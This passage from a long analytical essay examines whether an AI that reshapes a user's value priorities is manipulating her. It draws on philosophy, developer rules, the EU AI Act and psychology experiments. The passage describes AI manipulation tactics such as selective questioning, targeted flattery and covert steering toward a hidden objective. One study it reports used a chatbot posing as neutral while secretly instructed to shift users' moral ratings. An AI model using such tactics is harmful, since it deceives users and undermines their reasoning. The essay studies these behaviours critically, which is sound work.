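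*Intent* is the hardest of the four to do without, because a definition that omits it counts a system as a manipulator even if it stumbled on a harmful trick once while trying things at random. But nobody can yet say reliably when a definition that includes intent applies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition works in an experiment where the researchers have given the AI its hidden objective, but in Mara's ordinary chat, perhaps nobody knows whether the AI has one.

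An objective version of Noggle's account can apply to such a system, because observers can check whether Mara's beliefs were false or her attention lopsided without knowing why the AI did what it did. The version that uses the influencer's own standards applies only if the AI has views about what Mara ought to believe and feel. Klenk's account is the easiest to apply, but a system that can't care about anything is indifferent to everything, so if indifference were enough for manipulation, an honest chatbot would manipulate too. A more sensible test is whether the system operates as if giving good reasons mattered, or whether its designers took care that it would. A developer that trained a model only on how satisfied people felt, and never checked whether its replies helped them reason, would fail that test.

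### One challenge put to Mara in three ways

Suppose an AI challenges Mara's claim that advancement comes first. The AI's developer has no stake in her career, and nobody knows whether the AI has a goal.

The AI might argue openly. It could tell the user that it suspects craft matters more to her, cite her two refusals as evidence, admit that fear of failing would also explain them, and ask where she disagrees.

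The AI might instead ask selective questions without ever stating a view. It asks when she was last proud of her work, what she would miss as a manager, and whether she would take a title for work she is ashamed of, but it doesn't ask about fear.

Or it might flatter her by saying that most ambitious people never notice how empty titles are, but that she saw this years ago when she refused the posts. Unlike indiscriminate praise, this flattery favors one answer.

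| Is it manipulation? | Argued openly | Selective questions | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if they work only because she doesn't notice what they omit | Yes, if it works only because she doesn't notice its effect |
| Bypassing reason completely | No | No | No |
| Deliberate interference with her response to reasons (Renzo) | No | Only if the AI left out fear on purpose | Only if the AI meant the praise to replace reasons |
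| Faulty mental states (Noggle, objective version) | Only if the argument misleads her | Yes, if her fear deserved attention | Yes, if the praise is undeserved |
| Indifference to giving reasons (Klenk) | Only if it would have argued for whatever she found persuasive | Depends on how it picks questions | Yes |

Open argument does best, but it can still be dishonest. A fluent AI could argue equally well for advancement, whereas a friend with a real opinion about Mara would not argue the opposite with the same conviction an hour later. If the AI chose its side by guessing what Mara would enjoy hearing, Klenk would object even though every step of the argument was visible.

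Whether selective questions are manipulative depends most on facts that Mara can't observe. Any questioner has to leave things out and ask about some things before others, but that doesn't justify an AI in choosing its questions so that Mara can give only one answer. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer people towards better choices, sometimes argue that deliberate framing is harmless because some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who pushes a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. The simplest remedy is for the AI to say what it left out. If it had added "I haven't asked whether you were afraid", the same questions would have been much less objectionable.

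Flattering Mara about how perceptive she is gives her no reason to put craft first. The opening remark about titles could start an argument if the AI gave evidence for it. Praise isn't always flattery. If Mara had forgotten how carefully she thought about the second refusal, reminding her would be kind and informative.

### Byrnes's argument from free will

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems modelled loosely on the human brain, and he would like to give such a system a motive not to manipulate people. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the idea of manipulation may be too confused for this. An ontology here is a set of assumptions about what exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

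1. People intuitively treat a person's wants as an ultimate starting point, with nothing further back that causes them.
2. They call an action free if it traces back to the person's own will, and manipulated if it traces back to someone else's. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, Bob seems to be the real source of the action.
3. In fact, nobody's wants are a starting point. They all have causes in biology, upbringing and circumstance.
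4. So the intuitive line between counsel and manipulation doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

Strawson used a similar third premise to attack ultimate responsibility. Byrnes worries about how the premise would affect a very capable AI. The better the AI could predict people, the less sense it would make of the idea that their choices start with them. He adds that people call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, and notes that a famous book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not *How to Manipulate People*. An AI with the same habit could gradually change what people want while calling this advice.

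The argument is persuasive about how people talk, but less so about the philosophers' accounts. Neither Noggle's account, based on faulty beliefs, nor Klenk's, based on indifference, requires anyone's wants to be uncaused. One commenter on the post argues that we can describe deception without mentioning free will, as one party predictably giving another false beliefs and the other then acting in a way that serves the first party's aims. Byrnes replies that an idea can be a bundle of incoherent associations even when a similar, well-defined idea captures part of it. He says he wanted to leave open whether manipulation has a precise definition.

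His other premise, that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, is harder to answer. He says there may therefore be no fact about what Mara wants that an AI could respect or violate. This matters more when an AI asks a question that could tip her towards craft or advancement than when it lies about what managers do all day.

### Three substitutes for the intuitive line

Byrnes considers several candidates for a more exact distinction that might replace the intuitive one if it fails, and concludes that none of them solves his problem.

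In 2024, Max Harms suggested penalising an AI for moving people's values away from what they would have been if it had taken no action. He admitted that this would also discourage good influence, even talking about the history of philosophy, and offered it only as a stopgap. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. In the comments, Harms distinguished ultimate values from plans. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes only a plan, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into an AI's motives.

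Even with this amendment, the test is too strict in Mara's case. It would let the AI tell her about budget meetings, but if the open argument about her refusals changed how much she cared about advancement, the test would treat that argument as just as suspect as the flattery. It would also protect whatever ranking of values her parents had left her with.

An AI could count as advising Mara when it moves her towards the conclusion she would reach with unlimited time in good conditions, and as manipulating her when it moves her away from that conclusion. Byrnes thinks this test is worth considering, though he doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at it. He also asks whether such reflection has a definite result, citing Carlsmith, and whether a person might go mad if she had infinite time.

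Another problem with the test is that it depends only on where the influence leads. If Mara would eventually have put craft first, an AI could flatter her into doing so today and still count as an adviser. On Renzo's account, this is wrong because she would have reached the right answer for a bad reason. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may be justified, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better.

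**An AI that doesn't care what Mara ends up wanting** would give her relevant information without trying to produce any particular result. Byrnes finds this idea close to ordinary intuition but rejects it. He hopes future AI will discover important and surprising truths and explain them, and he doesn't think anyone can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands. He compares the AI he wants to a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps looking for clearer ways to correct people's confusions.

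One commenter proposes that an AI should work hard to make people understand the evidence and arguments, but shouldn't try to win them over by other means if they understand an argument and still reject it. Another would let an AI influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked it, and without the AI considering what they might do as a result. Byrnes may be right that this is too little for the research he has in mind, where the truth matters more than the listener's comfort. Mara's case is easier, because she can understand both explanations of her refusals and still have to decide on a ranking.

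But an AI with no preferred conclusion can still manipulate. For example, it might praise whatever Mara says and ignore her reasons. A good questioner would have to care how she reaches her conclusion without favoring a particular one.

### Consent and vague boundaries

Several commenters think Byrnes asks for too much precision. One says that influence isn't manipulation when people consent to it, as they do with a therapist or a life coach. Another replies that some clients later decide their therapist manipulated them. Clients consent because they expect a certain kind of help, which doesn't mean they approve of everything the therapist might do. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. But a manipulator can produce approval, as Beth's case showed, so the answer Mara gives beforehand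 is better evidence than the one she gives afterwards.

A related proposal in the comments uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. People normally trust their later opinions more than their present ones because they expect to know more by then. They make exceptions when they expect to be drunk or when someone has been undermining their grip on reality. The commenter calls a change of mind *legitimate* if the person could trust the process in advance. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust that way of acquiring a desire. Mara could decide before her session that she would trust a conversation that argued both sides but not one that kept complimenting her. The commenter admits that what makes a process legitimate is still a big question.

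The most general reply is that a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Cohen (2025) thinks no set of conditions defines manipulation. Instead, influences are more or less similar to the clearest cases, depending on features such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the target doesn't want. So some influences are clearly manipulative and others clearly aren't, with no sharp boundary between them. He also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use harmless non-rational influence to put each other at ease. If he is right, the AI's warmth could be manipulative without wronging Mara.

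This seems a good enough answer for judging conversations like hers. The wellbeing chatbot is close to one end, the open argument is close to the other, and people can disagree about the selective questions and still keep the distinction. The answer is less reassuring for the systems Byrnes has in mind. One commenter suggests that people could make the judgement themselves and tell an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative. Another replies that a capable system might find ways to influence them that they would have rejected beforehand but wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time. Byrnes similarly worries that an AI that learns from human judgement could slowly change the judgement it is supposed to follow.

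### What developers and EU law require

Rules for chatbots have to use the distinction even though it is vague. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts. It also tells the assistant not to flatter users. Together, these rules would discourage the selective questions and the flattery in Mara's case, but a rule against having an agenda is hard to apply to a model that leaves out her fear for no identifiable reason.

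The European Union's ban is much narrower. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, only if the techniques meet further conditions. They must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

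The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal written before the Act became law, suggested that a system could meet this condition without reasoning as a human does, as long as its behaviour made sense as planning towards an objective. This would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident.

The ban almost certainly would not cover flattery that only changed how Mara ranks her values. It is more likely to cover the wellbeing chatbot, because her manager set it up to deceive her and she might turn down a third promotion as a result. She would still have to show that the loss was significant and that she would otherwise have accepted the promotion, which would be hard because she had already refused twice.

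## What reflection does to people's values without AI

Mara's approval of her new ranking deserves less weight if people easily come to approve of a different one. Psychologists were studying how easily this happens long before people could consult chatbots. They have followed people's values for decades, asked people to justify their values, tried to change those values, and tricked people into defending answers they never gave.

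### How slowly values change

Reflection can find a person's values only if the person ranks them fairly consistently, and most people's rankings change little over the years. Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 young adults for eight years and found "substantial stability in basic personal values", even though many things in life change at that age, according to a passage quoted in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*.

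Values also keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before, according to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023). The paper used two German surveys that ran for 18 and 26 years, one of highly educated peace activists and one representative of the population. Such long surveys are rare. Most studies that follow the same adults last between three months and three years, and few use representative samples, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that Schwartz attributes changes in adults' values to events such as war or economic crisis, to physical ageing, and to turning points such as parenthood or retirement.

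This evidence favours the uncovering view over any version of the replacement view in which each new influence overwrites the last, but only moderately, because a stable value can still be a conditioned one. Mara's ambition may have lasted because her parents, and later her employers, never stopped rewarding it. Her memory may also have helped preserve it. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory that people vividly remember events that fit their values and rearrange their memories of events that don't.

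Momentary priorities change more easily. Rahman and colleagues explain that this is because a recent experience makes some ideas easier to bring to mind, and these influence people's judgements until the effect wears off. Priorities also depend on the situation. Howes and Gifford had people read a scenario in which protecting the environment conflicted with economic gain, then varied details such as how soon the harm or the profit would come. The importance people gave to each value varied with these details, except among those who had rated the two values equally.

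A questionnaire Mara filled in right after her session would therefore be weak evidence for either side, because her old ranking might return the next day. If it did, the AI would have neither replaced that ranking nor helped her discover a lasting new one.

### Asking people for their reasons

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) suspected that most people have never worked out why they hold their values, because hardly anyone questions those values. In three experiments, with 77, 138 and 144 students, they asked some participants to write down why values concerned with other people's welfare were or weren't important to them, and others to write about something else, such as which drinks they liked. Writing about the values changed how students rated them, and Russo and colleagues describe the change as a rise. Writing had no such effect when Maio and Olson supplied supporting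 arguments. In the third experiment, the new ratings predicted students' related attitudes less well than the old ones, but only among high self-monitors, people who adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them.

Being asked for reasons was enough to change these students' answers, since nobody praised them or argued with them. This moderately supports the articulation view, because writing out reasons should make little difference to a value that was already complete. Mara learned early to give the answer that won approval, so the result for self-monitors may apply to her. If it does, the ranking she reaches by giving reasons could fit her other attitudes worse than the one she started with.

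In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, mostly of cats. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then picked a poster to take home while nobody was watching. Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When a researcher phoned about 25 days later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice, judging by their answers to questions such as whether they had hung the poster up and how much they would sell it for.

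Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. The women listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then adopted the opinion their lists implied. The average correlation between the opinions implied by a woman's reasons and her later ratings was 0.93. The researchers think the women forgot these reasons over the next few weeks and returned to their usual taste.

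If that is right, the experiment supports only half of the uncovering view. The women had a taste before anyone questioned them and still had it afterward, but thinking about reasons led them away from it. On that account, women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster should have been about as happy as the control group, yet they were less satisfied too, though the groups are too small to make much of this. Choosing a poster is also a matter of preference, so the result is weak evidence about a value as general as putting craft before advancement. But AI-assisted reflection consists largely of giving reasons, and it is much easier to say "my parents pushed me" than to describe what it is like to finish a piece of work well.

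Other experiments suggest that the kind of reflection matters. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. Students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams agreed less with the experts. This is weaker evidence than the poster study, since someone who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken. Wilson and colleagues also cite studies in which people who attended to a feeling, without trying to explain it, didn't change their attitudes in this way.

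Hixon and Swann (1993) found in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* that reflection can help. In one of four experiments, people who had a chance to think about themselves rated themselves in ways that matched their friends' impressions of them. This modestly supports the uncovering view, because the friends presumably formed those impressions before the experiment. The benefits depended on what kind of introspection people did and for how long.

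### Deliberate attempts to change values

Around 1970 the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a method called self-confrontation, in which he showed students that their peers ranked freedom well above equality. He suggested this meant that those peers cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many students then moved equality up their own rankings, and Rokeach reported that the change was still measurable more than a year later. He thought the students changed their rankings because they were dissatisfied with themselves when they saw that the rankings conflicted with their idea of who they were. If he was right, the method relied on something the students already cared about, which favours the uncovering view. But Rokeach chose which conflict to show them, much as the AI chose whether to ask Mara about craft or fear.

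In a 2009 experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, Gregory Maio and three co-authors randomly assigned 175 students to a control group or to one of four groups, each with a different target: self-transcendence, self-enhancement, openness to change or conservation. The students in the four groups ranked their own values, saw an invented ranking in which their peers put the target first, read a short essay in its favour, and wrote about why their peers might value it so highly. Overall, the target values became more important to them and the opposite values less so.

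This experiment is the closest parallel to the two versions of Mara from before chatbots. Which values a student came to rate more highly depended on chance, so the students can't all have been discovering what had already mattered most to them. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that a challenge can move priorities in whichever direction the challenger picks, but much weaker evidence that it replaced anyone's values, because the researchers didn't check later whether the change had lasted. Hollen also found that persuasive messages could change how important people said a value was.

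Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles. The effect sizes reported in the articles were small to medium on average. Researchers often express them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives four examples.

| What participants did | Participants | Change in values | Later check |
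|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at ten pictures of Western or Chinese culture | 179 students | Personal-focus values rose after Western pictures (*d* = 0.40), social-focus values after Chinese ones (*d* = 0.43) | None |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | 154 adolescents, about half in a control group | Concern for all people and nature rose (*d* = 0.40), conservation fell (*d* = 0.53) | None |
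| Spent 30 minutes on tasks about helping others | 36 students, half in a control group | Self-transcendence rose (*d* = 0.53) | In a further experiment, still higher after four weeks (*d* = 0.43) |
| Lived in a sealed space simulator for 180 days | 4 adults | Benevolence rose (*d* = 2.08), concern for all people and nature fell (*d* = 1.82) | Three days after leaving |

The pictures and the film gave people almost nothing to reason about, so they probably changed people's priorities only for the moment. The simulator had by far the largest effects. Russo and colleagues infer from it that adapting to a new situation changes values more than anything else in their review, but a sample of four people can't support much of a conclusion.

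Arieli, Grant and Sagiv designed the 30-minute session. Students read evidence about the benefits of focusing on other people, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that kindness matters. A control group did similar tasks about personality. In another experiment, students who did the kindness tasks were also more likely to act helpfully (*d* = 0.64), which makes it less likely that they were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

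The effect lasted four weeks, too long for a passing mood, so this is the review's best evidence that a short exercise can have a lasting influence on values. It moderately favours the replacement view, since every task supported the same side. But most of the students probably cared about kindness beforehand, and the session may have strengthened that concern rather than replacing it with something foreign to them.

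Hirose tried something closer to open reflection. Participants imagined how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values, without the exercise targeting any particular one. Their ratings rose immediately afterwards, but three months later the rise persisted only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have kept some of these high. A general rise in ratings also doesn't show how people rank their values. Mara could come to care more about craft, friends and promotion and still not know which to choose.

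Other experiments bear on Carl Rogers's claim that people who feel accepted recover their own way of valuing. Mikulincer and colleagues made people feel secure, for instance by having them remember a parent comforting them in distress. These people then rated benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare as more important than a control group did. The results fit both Rogers's view, on which he could say that security let people notice a concern they had been too anxious to feel, and Skinner's, on which remembered warmth is just another influence. They also suggest that a chatbot's reassuring tone could affect Mara's ranking even if its questions were balanced.

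The review has weaknesses that probably make the effects look larger and more general than they are. Most participants were students, and most were women. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that journals are less likely to publish experiments that fail. Also, 14 of the 25 experiments tried only to make people more concerned about others, a change many people welcome. Researchers know less about how easily a conversation could make someone more ambitious.

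### Defending answers they never gave

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

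Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used the same trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Half the group rated general principles, such as whether protecting people's privacy matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then came off the questionnaire, leaving the original ratings beside statements that meant the opposite. The experimenter asked people to read aloud three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter then summed up each answer ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain it.

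Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversed answers, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The answers they failed to correct had moved by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they weren't just indifferent. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports similar results from a later experiment, in which participants accepted 39% of the altered answers and 72% missed at least one.

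In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues reversed people's answers on political issues in two experiments, the first with 140 participants. People who came to believe that they held the opposite opinion, and reasoned in support of it, could end up with lastingly different attitudes. Strandberg's 2020 thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, concludes that *confabulation*, inventing reasons and sincerely believing them, is an important part of how this change happens. Strandberg and colleagues note that political opinions can be stable in everyday life and become flexible once people start arguing for them.

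These experiments are strong evidence against one argument for the uncovering view, that people recognise the result as their own. The experimenter's summary isn't very different from an AI's proposed wording. If people can recognise themselves in the reverse of their own answer, Mara's "yes, that's me" is weak evidence. The experiments favour the articulation and replacement views about equally. They fit Chater's idea that people improvise their values, but the lasting changes began with a lie about what people had said, and they are the clearest case here of an outside influence replacing one opinion with another.

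### Why a new value can feel old

People can also believe that a new value was there all along for reasons other than a false memory. In "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people to judge which parts of somebody else's character belonged to that person's true self. Participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good, and those who disagreed about what was good also disagreed about which behaviour reflected the true self. It made little difference whether the behaviour came from a feeling or a considered belief, so participants weren't simply assuming that feelings reveal more of the true self than beliefs do.

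Those participants were judging other people, so the finding applies to Mara only if she judges herself the same way. If she does, her sense of discovery has an ordinary explanation in both versions of her story, which is that whatever she now thinks best seems to be the real her. In the craft version, she comes to think that careful work and friendship are better things to live for than a title. In the advancement version, she may admire the courage of going after what she wants. In either case, the feeling is not evidence about what she valued last year.

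Bain and colleagues ran a related experiment, described by Russo and colleagues, in which they told some participants that a value such as ambition or helpfulness was part of human nature and told others that it was a product of society. People rated the same values as more important when they thought of them as natural. Telling Mara that a love of craft has always been in her might similarly make it matter more to her, whether or not the claim is true.

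This evidence doesn't help decide between the replacement and articulation views. It also doesn't refute the uncovering view, since people may feel they have discovered something when they really have. But it adds a reason to expect Mara to say "always did" whichever view is right.

### How defenders of the uncovering view can reply

One reply is that these experiments don't test deep values. Opinions about faces, posters and email surveillance are attitudes, which *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) defines as likes and dislikes towards anything people can evaluate. Someone could misremember her answer about surveillance and still be clear that her children matter more to her than her salary.

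Some of the results support this reply. In the 2012 experiment, people noticed the reversal more often when they had felt strongly about the statement. Politically active people were also better at catching reversed statements about current controversies than reversed general principles. But people missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme ratings, 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, and people caught reversed statements of principle, which are closer to values, no more often than reversed statements about the news. The reply therefore succeeds against the conclusion that people have no deep values, but it is less successful in defending Mara's acceptance of a sentence about what matters *most* to her, because that sentence resembles a survey item more than it resembles her concern for a particular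 friend.

A better reply is that a shift after giving reasons may be a correction. Maio and Olson's students had probably never asked themselves why equality mattered, so their second answer might be the more accurate one. Two later studies fit this interpretation. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) found that people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated others more equally than people who had only been reminded of the value. Similarly, people who had thought about their reasons for valuing helpfulness were more helpful than people who had rated their positive feelings about it. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) found that people who had worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a later message attacking it. People who had only adopted a new opinion to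 suit the occasion would be less likely to act on it or keep it under pressure.

These results are good evidence that reasoning about a value can do more than change how people rate it. But they fit both the uncovering view and the articulation view. People may have acted on equality because reflection reminded them how much they cared about it, or because it gave them new reasons to. The researchers chose the value in each case, so the results concern how firmly people hold a value, not how they rank it against others.

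Whether giving reasons corrects people or misleads them may depend on how well they know the subject. In the poster experiment, the effects were largest among women who had taken few art courses, although the numbers were too small to be certain. Wilson and colleagues think that people who know a subject well have more consistent beliefs about it, so the reasons that come to mind are likely to match what they already felt. Mara has done her present job for years but has never managed anyone, so her reasons for loving craft are more likely to reflect how she already felt than her reasons for wanting or not wanting the senior post are.

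## What conversations with AI do to people's values

In most of the older experiments, researchers picked a value, such as helpfulness or equality, and tried to strengthen it. An AI that helps someone think through a decision may have no such aim, so its effect on that person's value priorities is harder to predict. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 200 American adults, who gave written advice on three dilemmas from Reddit. One was about a better-paid job in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from his family, who rely on the rent he pays and on his care for a younger sibling.

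### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

After advising on each dilemma, participants answered 19 questions about themselves from Schwartz's questionnaire. They advised on the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, compiled from the three models' restatements of the dilemma. Both groups saw the label "Thinking partner" on the screen.

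The main measure compares values that serve a person's own interests with values that concern other people:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of questions about each group of values, and a score of zero means that the person gives both sides equal weight. To isolate what the conversation added, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the readers' change from the talkers' change:

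effect of the conversation = (change in personal focus among talkers) − (change among readers)

The effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). These effects are about as large as those of experiments that openly promoted a value. All four groups started slightly on the social side, and the three that talked to an AI ended slightly on the personal side.

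Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, accounted for the shift. Participants' raw ratings of self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people, fell by 0.2 points at most. Self-transcendence dropped in the ranking mainly because their average rating of all the values rose. Talking took almost four minutes longer than reading, so some of the effect may have come from the extra time to think.

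### How much of the shift faded

After the third task, which took only about six minutes, the difference between talkers and readers had almost disappeared. The talkers' scores fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the readers' scores rose by 0.11, as the talkers' had earlier. The readers' rise closed roughly a third of the gap.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each group's average priorities had moved around Schwartz's circle of values. Right after the conversation, the three AI groups were 0.36 to 0.41 points from where they had started. After the third task they were still 0.22 to 0.24 points away, while the readers, who had not talked to an AI, were 0.17 points away. The AI's extra influence was therefore brief, but people did not necessarily return to their original priorities. Advising three strangers in half an hour may have shifted everyone's priorities a little.

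The conversations may also have had a delayed effect. By the third task, the talkers differed less from one another in how sharply they ranked their values, although they hadn't come to agree on which values to put first. This result is harder to interpret, partly because the readers had become more varied.

The result fits neither the uncovering view nor the replacement view very well, because a newly discovered value that someone had held all along, or one that had truly replaced another, should stay prominent for more than a few minutes. But it isn't a strong test of either view. Participants were advising other people, and nobody challenged the participants' own values or asked them to endorse a new ranking. Mara's AI did both, which might have made its influence last longer or put her on her guard.

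The experiment is more directly relevant to interpreting results collected right after a conversation. Rahman and colleagues point out that a profile of someone's values taken then may partly reflect whatever the conversation made prominent. The same caution applies to the values cards in the 2024 trial, which participants approved at the end of the interview, and to Mara's "always did".

### Signs that a person has been influenced

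Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and the quality of its replies. Together these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, too little to distinguish from chance. A study of 150 people could have missed a modest link, but it found no sign that those who liked or trusted the AI most were the ones it influenced. Mara can't use how much she liked talking to the AI to judge how much it affected her.

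Mara's choice of words might tell her slightly more. Rahman and colleagues found that each person's advice shared more words and meaning with the messages they had received than with those the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. People rarely copied whole phrases, and those who borrowed more didn't shift their values more. So if Mara uses the AI's phrase for her love of craft, she knows where she got the phrase but still can't tell whether the love of craft came from the AI too.

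The models' replies were much more alike than what the participants wrote. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, one model's replies to different participants had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' writing. This gives some support to the worry that people who consult the same few systems will meet fewer competing influences. But the participants' advice didn't become measurably more alike.

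### Whether the models' own values explain the direction

Rahman and colleagues suspect that three models from different companies moved people the same way because the models share a bias. They review audits in which commercial models expressed values typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The pattern held when researchers reworded the questions, translated them, or asked the models to play a different character. Models' own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire also differed from those of human samples. People in these societies tend to give more weight to autonomy and achievement, so a model with this bias might well focus on what the advice seeker stands to gain.

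The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The audits measured what models write, and other work in the same review found that the values a model expresses depend on the task and partly mirror the user's. Rahman and colleagues didn't report which values the models stressed in these conversations. All three models might instead tend to ask what the advice seeker wants, as counsellors do, which would favour personal interests whatever values the models had absorbed. The participants were also Americans, who live in one of the societies the models supposedly resemble, so it isn't obvious why that resemblance would have influenced them.

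Whatever its cause, the shift would have moved Mara towards advancement. A general bias like this could help explain the advancement version of her story, in which she ends up surer of her ambition. It does less to explain the craft version, in which she comes to value close ties more than achievement. For that version, a critic would have to blame the particular questions the AI asked.

### Conversations designed to change a judgement

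The models in that experiment were instructed not to push, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that was instructed to push without admitting it. The final sample was 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each saw eight scenes of mildly bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler or a father requiring his son to become a pilot like him. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them gave a third rating.

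For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the act. Its prompt described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but also included instructions on which way to move the rating. If the participant's first rating was below 5, the chatbot was to raise points such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. If it was above 5, the chatbot was to raise pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenes, a second chatbot discussed a topic unrelated to morality, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

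Only 26 of the 47 people initially rated any of the discussed scenes below 5, so the comparison of all three conditions covers those 26. The last two rows of the table cover everyone who came back.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
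| Talked about something else | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People became stricter by about 1.25 points in five minutes, a large shift on a nine-point scale. They became more lenient by about half a point or less. The same people moved in both directions, so the chatbot can't simply have made them stricter or more lenient about wrongdoing in general.

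The reported effect sizes are less reliable than these averages. The largest effect after two weeks is *d* = 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text. Both figures are much bigger than the averages suggest. Dividing the change by the typical spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 for the stricter view, both just after the conversation and two weeks later. Teng and colleagues' tests showed no difference between the second and third ratings, although they describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks.

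### Steering or second thoughts

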